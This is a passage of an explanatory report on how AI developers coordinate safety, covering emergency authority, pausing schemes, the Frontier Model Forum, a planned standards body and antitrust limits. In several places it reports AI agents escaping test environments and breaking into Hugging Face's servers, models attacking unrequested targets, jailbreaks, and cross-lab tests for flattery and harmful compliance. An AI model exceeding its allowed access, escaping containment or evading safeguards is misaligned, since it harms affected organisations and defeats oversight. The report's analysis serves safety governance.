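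The calculation leaves out the upkeep of a prepared body on standby. At 0.5 a week, this would come to 26 a year. In a long emergency, a prepared body is worth 84.2 more than liaison followed by a new body, so its benefit would cover its upkeep if such an emergency occurred about every three years. The calculation also omits what companies lose by giving up control, and the possibility that rivals will withhold information from either arrangement.

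The calculation spreads the benefits evenly over time, so it leaves out sudden, irreversible harm, which is its most serious omission. Suppose there is a 2% chance of losing 1,000 in the first week, and only someone with authority over several companies could prevent it. Having that authority ready would be worth 20, as much as the body's set-up cost, but a body that opened in week 27 would be too late to prevent the loss.

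### How can authority be ready before an emergency?

Emergencies require authority that is hard to establish once they begin. The parties then have little time to agree on who is in charge, what that person may order and who will pay. The Allies appointed Foch within five days of the German attack, but they had already been fighting together for more than three years. Electric utilities avoid the problem by agreeing on the terms for borrowed crews before a storm.

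American emergency services use the Incident Command System to set up lines of authority in advance, which they use only when needed. Californian fire services developed the system in the 1970s after a disastrous wildfire season. The first qualified person to reach an incident takes command. At a small fire, that person may do all the managing. If the fire spreads, the commander can appoint people to run operations, planning, logistics and finance, and they can appoint others. Each supervisor usually directs three to seven people. Command can pass to someone better qualified after a briefing, and the commander closes posts as the work shrinks.

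When several agencies have legal responsibility for an incident, they can set up a unified command, in which each agency names an incident commander. The commanders share a command post, agree as equals on one action plan and direct a single staff, so everyone below them receives one set of instructions. Each agency keeps its own legal authority and remains accountable for its own actions.

In July 2026, a unified command might have had one commander from OpenAI and one from Hugging Face. OpenAI's commander could have stopped the tests while Hugging Face's isolated the affected servers, and a joint staff could have combined the evidence each company held. Neither company would have had to take orders from the other. But the companies would have needed to agree beforehand on who could see confidential data and what would happen if the commanders disagreed.

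Shared procedures are not enough on their own. British emergency services have a common protocol, JESIP, that tells them to meet at the scene, avoid jargon and make decisions by the same method. CREST's *The Psychology of Interoperability*, a review by a British security research centre, found that the services' coordination problems had not eased. Training had concentrated on commanders and neglected the operational staff, who also have to work together. For AI developers, this suggests that security engineers should take part in joint exercises along with executives.

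### Filing plans in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers lack this kind of preparation. Their safety policies describe how each company will try to prevent harm, and often name the test results that would trigger stronger safeguards. But they contain little about how developers, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The paper appeared in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

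Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. A company that prepares bears the cost itself, but everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players invested far less in preventing a catastrophe when they did not know exactly what would trigger it, even though they preferred to cooperate.

The paper recommends precommitment, shared protocols and standing venues, and gives examples of each from other fields. Under the International Health Regulations, countries commit in advance to report certain health threats within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an accident. In the United States, designated agencies regularly bring together the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

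Mengesha proposes combining these ideas in a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each company or agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For example, a developer might promise to suspend similar tests within two hours if an agent reached an outside system, and to warn other developers within a day. The registry could keep sensitive plans confidential, and companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

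Mengesha proposes this design but does not report a trial of it. Mengesha warns that companies could file impressive plans they don't intend to follow, that participants might mistake a filed plan for real readiness, and that industry or officials could influence which scenarios the panel chooses. A basic version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Mengesha argues that even this would be better than waiting for a perfect system, because each participant would know more about what the others would do.

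### Agreeing in advance to pause

Alaga and Schuett made an early proposal for a joint response in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper sets out four versions:

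- Each developer decides voluntarily whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
- Developers agree with one another to pause under defined conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Voluntary pauses could start immediately, but they offer little protection if each company gains by continuing while its rivals stop. An agreement or a shared auditor would take time to negotiate, and legislation would usually take longer. Developers could begin with voluntary pauses while working on a stronger arrangement, much as they could use liaison while building a joint body. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a major obstacle.

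OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow work on Astra resembled the start of this process, but it did not oblige any other developer to slow down. In a coordinated pause, one faulty test could halt work at several companies, so the developers would need a quick way to check a failed result.

### How can emergency powers end on time?

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency that justified them. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends a declared emergency after a year unless the president renews it. For more than four decades, successive presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. An expiry date does little to limit emergency powers if the person who holds them can easily extend them.

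A director appointed to handle an intrusion might still have access to competing AI developers' secrets long after the danger had passed. A pause that began as a safety measure could become a way to limit competition. The director's staff would have jobs to protect, and companies that benefited from the restrictions might be reluctant to lift them.

Developers could give any joint authority a short term, perhaps 14 days, and require each participant to approve an extension. Koremenos's research suggests that end dates can also help persuade participants to join. A term that is too short could leave nobody in charge during an emergency, so the agreement should allow quick extensions. If one company refused to extend, the others could continue without its staff and data.

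The agreement should define what starts and ends the emergency. An intrusion into another company's systems could activate the director's powers, which could lapse after investigators find no further activity for seven days. These triggers are hard to set well. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed warnings let harm build up.

Someone other than the director should review each use of the powers, including whether the director gave orders outside the agreed scope. The review could also change the triggers before the next emergency. Incident commanders plan how to send people and equipment home while the response is still under way. AI developers could likewise decide at the start when borrowed engineers will return to their employers and who will check that the director's staff have deleted the companies' confidential data.

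## What have AI companies set up among themselves?

AI companies run one standing forum and have experimented with looser arrangements, and three companies are planning a joint body. No company-run arrangement described in public documents lets an outsider stop a training run or hold back a release. The table lists the arrangements by how much authority they delegate, starting with the least, and gives the nearest of the six forms for each.

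| Arrangement | What it does | Nearest form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles | State shared aims | None | New on 4 December |
| Frontier Model Forum | Lets six companies exchange safety information | Standing forum | Running |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Had each company test the other's models | Parallel arrangement | One round, in 2025 |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside testers lasting access to a company | Parallel arrangement, without a joint agreement | Anthropic has started; OpenAI has promised to follow |
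| Project Glasswing | Gives other companies access to an Anthropic model so they can repair software | Lead participant | Began in April 2026 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Would set safety standards and accredit auditors | Joint body | Still a plan |

King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the companies did not design the text to shape future regulation. The principles are a weaker form of coordination than liaison because they don't give each company someone to contact.

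### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

The founders wanted a trusted way to share safety information, but the members took until March 2025 to sign an agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

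- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around those safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

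Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to design a test or fix a weakness in their own systems. This restriction matters because a company that reports a dangerous capability also tells its rivals what its model can do.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. The forum says this made members' models safer, but it does not say how many warnings they exchanged or name a flaw that a member fixed as a result. The forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership.

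In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the forum to share signs that rivals were copying their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, or training another model on its outputs. The companies probably found it easier to cooperate on this than on most safety questions, because copying threatens the revenue of all three.

The Frontier Model Forum's May policy brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, and all participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing and recovering from the damage, and the affected developer normally leads it. The forum warns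 that a duty to report incidents does not give anyone the ability to respond to them.

The brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other early signs of trouble. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That is a reasonable concern, but the forum's members would have to file the reports themselves, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow.

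Later that month, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet during tests. This seems to fit the agreement's autonomy category, but the agreement did not require OpenAI to report it. If a warning was shared through the forum before OpenAI's public disclosure in July, it did not prompt Anthropic to search its own records.

The forum has some features of a joint body, since its staff write guidance and maintain the systems for confidential sharing. But the main question is who decides, and each member still chooses what to share and how to act on what is shared, so it remains a standing forum.

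### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They planned the exercise together, but each company chose its own tests and wrote its own report, so this was a parallel arrangement. Both companies switched off some filters that would have interfered with the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

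*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude played the user and invented situations that might lead a model to misbehave. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations. The misuse scores were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

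Overall, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged them to cooperate. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models refused less often but gave more false answers.

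These comparisons are rough, and both companies warned against making precise ones. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and OpenAI took some of its prompts from attacks its testers had developed against its own models. Claude also scored the models, including itself, although it usually could not see which model it was scoring.

The exercise still gave each company something it could not easily produce alone. OpenAI valued Anthropic's unusual scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

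A more serious gap in the exercise as oversight was that it covered only models already available to customers. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the two reports appeared, and neither company had agreed to delay a product because of the other's findings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later ran with fewer safeguards than the customer versions, so tests of public models would not have covered them.

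OpenAI wrote that more standardised testing tools would make future rounds easier. Neither company appears to have published a second round by early December 2026.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This is his personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

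Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He does not propose to stop training models. His plan has three steps, each of which needs the consent of more people than the last.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company, by itself | Anthropic has started |
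| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with government help | Three companies are planning common standards; no common limit on pace is public |
| Global coordination | Governments, including authoritarian ones | Mostly still to come |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts with continuing access to a company, much like an employee's. Amodei gives the example of METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

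Amodei compares Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have government backing, however, while the evaluators depend on a voluntary commitment that Anthropic could presumably withdraw. The evaluators can reveal a problem, but Amodei doesn't describe them as having any power to stop a training run.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the responses other company leaders posted the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment in that post. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

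Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. A company can slow down alone, as OpenAI had already done that summer, but its rivals need a way to check such a promise. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to verify commitments on pace. They would help most if developers are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it were confident that the others would too. The evaluators' findings would then have to reach rivals in some form.

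The second step is harder because it requires competitors to agree on how fast they may improve their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. If each company applied a common limit to itself, the arrangement would still be parallel, but much more demanding than sharing test methods.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined five principles for legislation:

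- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- pacing of the most advanced models

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. His move towards legislation fits the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a law could bind rivals that would never sign a voluntary agreement.

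Amodei expects voluntary action to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible practice attracts people to a company and rivals competing for staff copy it. He says this has happened repeatedly since he helped found Anthropic. Altman's promise on evaluators came within a day of the essay, which fits this account, but giving outsiders access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

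### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort, in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations, including competitors such as Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. They could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

This is a limited example of a lead participant. Anthropic supplied the model and chose who could use it, while each partner kept control of its own systems and staff. The project gave the partners a shared defense against a dangerous capability, but they had no say in how Anthropic trained or released its models, so oversight of the model stayed with Anthropic.

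A joint effort that depends on a leader's model can stop without warning if the leader has to withdraw it. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary placed two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls within days of their launch. According to TechCentral, Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight and restored access about two weeks later.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

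The June shutdown also increased interest in a more predictable process. In July, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most advanced models. He based the proposal on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. He stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains Google DeepMind's chair.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a process that would start voluntarily and could become compulsory:

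1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model above certain scores would count as "Frontier-class".
2. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.
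4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so companies could not train their models to pass them. Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

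The body would have far more delegated authority at the fourth step than at the second. At first, it could only advise a developer that chose to submit its model. A compulsory test would let it veto releases in the American market, which would require a law or some other government action.

Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers, but he does not say who would decide that one was necessary. If the body could only call the companies together, it would have what NATO calls coordinating authority. If it could order all of them to slow down, it would come close to joint command over the pace of development.

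Several competitors praised the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters, and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. The three leading companies still disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, while Altman preferred an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

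Critics doubted that a voluntary start would be enough. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said the plan needed independent audits and a clear route from voluntary to compulsory rules. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, similarly observed that international standards bodies in banking and finance worked because countries or firms that ignored them faced real penalties.

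*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, accepts the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but identifies problems that FINRA does not have. A body that could see every developer's unreleased models would be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. It would also depend on companies for access, which they currently grant one release at a time.

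One proposal would separate three jobs that Hassabis would give to one organisation. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions would carry out the tests. Companies would jointly commit to several years of funding and access, so that none could quietly withdraw either. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but the standards would need enough public or charitable funding.

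Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the science of testing is immature. A certificate describes a model on one day, and the model may soon change. They would rather certify a company's safety processes and its continuing monitoring, and state plainly that early results are provisional.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Journalists published the first detailed account of the plan nine days later.

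The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Most public information about its design comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, so the details may change.

李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, lists four main functions:

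- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- defining how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The third function could be especially useful because developers have published many safety commitments in their own terms, and a common definition would let an auditor check several companies the same way.

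The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add tests to the government's programme. It was unclear how the two organisations would divide the work.

Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The organisers did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open-source models in the first round, but could bring them in if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that the reports did not specify the authority's enforcement powers. Without such powers, it could accredit auditors but could not make a company act on their findings.

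The reported candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser had varied backgrounds:

- Sriram Krishnan advised the Trump administration on AI.
- Arati Prabhakar ran the White House science office under President Biden.
- Condoleezza Rice is a former secretary of state.
- David Friedberg is an entrepreneur and investor.
- Beth Barnes founded METR.
- Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre.

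ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 notes that the companies had not formally contacted everyone on the list. Two of the possible scientific advisers have ties to the field, which shows how hard it could be to find independent experts. Barnes's organisation evaluates frontier developers and might want accreditation from SAFA, and Christiano has a role at the parent organisation of one of the founding companies. Requiring advisers to stay out of certain decisions could limit these conflicts.

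Hassabis had wanted industry to mostly fund a body under federal supervision. A body the companies founded themselves would probably also rely on their money, but without federal supervision. The Trump administration had considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. Stan says that plan failed because it lacked support within the administration. 李 adds that it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

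As planned, SAFA would therefore lack two of FINRA's main sources of power, compulsory membership and a government agency that can back its decisions. It would be a joint body with modest authority, closer to the nuclear industry's inspection institute if that institute had no federal regulator behind it. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by setting up a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem.

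As of early December 2026, neither the companies nor established news outlets appear to have announced SAFA's launch, though some news aggregators describe it as already running. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted a standards body to be operating before the end of the year.

### Meta's refusal and the cartel charge

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta prefers decentralised oversight, in which each company is responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang similarly calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves.

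Meta seems willing to share warnings and accept audits, but not to let a body founded by its rivals write the standards. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members all signed the agreement on sharing information. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Meta has also signed the White House Accord, under which companies set up their own internal controls and hire outside auditors.

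There is a reasonable case for leaving each company to look after itself, because testing methods are immature and a single mistaken standard could lead every developer to make the same error. But the incidents of July and August 2026 show a weakness in this approach. Anthropic and Meta each had a model break out during work with the same testing partner, Irregular, and a common standard for such tests might have protected both.

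Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, objects to the plan. On 13 September, he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves or keep others out. The Straits Times reports that Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect.

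The largest developers would find it easier to comply with complicated rules. As Axios points out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle more. The founding companies would also influence the benchmarks used to decide which competitors need testing.

Hassabis's proposal, published two months before Gomez's accusation, would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and give open-source developers seats on the board. Any company could join by building a sufficiently capable model. These protections would meet some of Gomez's concerns if SAFA adopted them, but its membership rules were still undecided in September.

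Gomez's later conduct fits his claim that he objects to who controls the rules, not to safety standards. In November, Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that several governments also backed. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign.

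The charge is harder to answer when companies agree to limit the pace of development. Companies that share a test can still compete on everything else, but a shared speed limit would restrict competition directly and could keep companies in the order they started. Amodei argues that coordination would let frontier developers do vital safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. That makes the plan more attractive to the leaders, but a company trying to catch up could see it as a reason to refuse.

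## What may competing developers lawfully agree on?

Competing AI developers can lawfully share most safety information and test each other's models, but an agreement to slow down could be illegal even if everyone involved sincerely fears a disaster. The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

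Section 1 applies only to agreements, so OpenAI took little antitrust risk when it chose by itself to pause some of its training in the summer of 2026. Anthropic could have paused on the same day for the same reason, as long as the two companies had no understanding about it.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce the law. Customers and rivals can also sue for three times what they lost, and a federal agency that approves of an agreement cannot stop them.

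### Outright condemnation and the rule of reason

Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without asking what effect they had or why the companies made them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group, because courts have so often found them harmful. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

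Companies that agree to limit output usually make fewer goods to raise the price. Subscribers to an AI developer's models pay partly for continued improvements. If rivals agree to improve their models more slowly, a court could decide that they are supplying less of what their customers pay for. Holland & Knight contrasts companies that promise to slow down together with companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable.

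A safety motive may not make the agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which barred members from competing on price. The society argued that engineers who bid against one another would cut corners and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is the problem. Developers who say that racing makes them careless would be making a very similar argument.

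A court can still weigh safety as a benefit to competition when it makes the product better, such as when joint testing gives customers more reliable models. It is harder for a court to count protection for outsiders, such as Hugging Face in July 2026, who never bought the model that harmed them.

### From a shared warning to a joint slowdown

The table rates the legal risk of five agreements. The ratings are judgements based on older cases and lawyers' commentary, because American courts do not appear to have ruled on any such agreement among AI developers.

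| Agreement | What a company can no longer decide alone | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Nothing | Low |
| Common tests | Which shared tests to run | Low, but higher for unreleased models |
| Common auditor | Nothing, unless a rival's failed test can stop its work | Low to high |
| Common release threshold | When a model is ready to sell | Moderate to high |
| Joint slowdown | How fast to improve its product | Very high |

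A developer that warns its rivals about a new jailbreak gives them technical information, and each rival decides for itself what to do with it. The legal risk increases if the warning also reveals a launch date or a price. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that rivals with this kind of information can compete less hard without ever agreeing to do so.

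Common tests are also fairly safe legally. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing lawful because courts would judge it under the rule of reason. Testing unreleased models is more sensitive because it shows a rival what is coming. An article in Lawfare suggests this worry may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

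A common auditor creates little antitrust risk if it reports separately to each company, but it could create more if it passes one client's plans to another. In two recent cases about pricing software, federal appeals courts asked whether the software pooled competitors' private information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). A court might also ask whether a common auditor pools its clients' private information.

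The risk is much greater under the shared-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, in which every developer stops certain work if any one of them fails a test. Felstead observes that one company's failure would then restrict another company's output. The developers could reply that the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. They could also cite a 1984 case about college sports, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because competitors cannot offer a league without some common rules. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies can sell models without a shared auditor.

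Developers might agree on a common release threshold, under which no member would sell a model with a given hacking score until it passes a containment test. Industries often set technical standards, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. But a standard can also keep rivals out. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit, claiming that plastic conduit was a fire hazard, packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep it out of the association's electrical code. A plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel makers immunity. AI developers would reduce their legal risk by letting outsiders help set the threshold and leaving each company free to depart from it.

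A joint slowdown is the legally riskiest of the five. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn outright a contract to pause research, and Vinson & Elkins considers even the rule of reason a fragile defence. A similar case arose in 1969, when the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. They had allegedly delayed a safety improvement, whereas AI developers want to delay the dangerous product, but in both cases rivals would be agreeing not to outpace one another.

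### Why a handshake is no safer than a contract

Legal risk depends mainly on what the companies agree to do. A spoken promise to delay the next generation of models would be legally riskier than a hundred-page contract on exchanging jailbreaks. An informal agreement may be harder to prove, but it can still be unlawful.

A formal written agreement can help, because it can list the information that staff must not exchange and state that each company makes its own release decisions. Some legal protections also require a contract. Delegating authority is more of a problem, because a joint body that can block every member's product takes away the independent decisions that antitrust law protects. SAFA, the standards authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, would therefore face more antitrust risk if it moved from accrediting auditors to controlling releases.

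### The request for a waiver

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that when Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, he asked the government to mediate between laboratories or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

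Altman and Amodei may not disagree about the law. Altman was talking about consistent safety requirements, and companies can do a good deal of work on those without a waiver. Amodei's plan also included limits on the rate of progress, which are much harder to defend.

Four current and former officials responded within about a week. An article on Mondaq collects their statements:

- **Andrew Ferguson**, chairman of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new rivals.
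- **Stanley Woodward**, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work, and offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.
- **Lina Khan**, a former FTC chair, said that AI companies are already subject to laws against dangerous products.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, who ran the Antitrust Division before Woodward, said that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not prohibit it.

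None of them said that a joint slowdown would be lawful. Their view that existing law is good enough therefore supports Altman's position on tests and warnings, but it does not address Amodei's point about pace.

The companies kept asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As far as public reports show, neither had granted one by early December. The voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September commits them to meet regularly and set safety standards, but gives them no immunity.

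### The missing guidelines

Part of the uncertainty comes from a gap in official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies no longer considered them reliable for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked the public for ideas for a replacement, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. The agencies do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

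The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could take its place. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticises the withdrawal for removing these protections. But Felstead thinks the zones would rarely have helped frontier developers, which are few and large. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked for new guidance specifically for AI safety and security.

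### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the four companies made subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They ask for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

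The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' same-day replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. This could discourage other companies from raising legal questions in public, though they could still ask the Justice Department privately.

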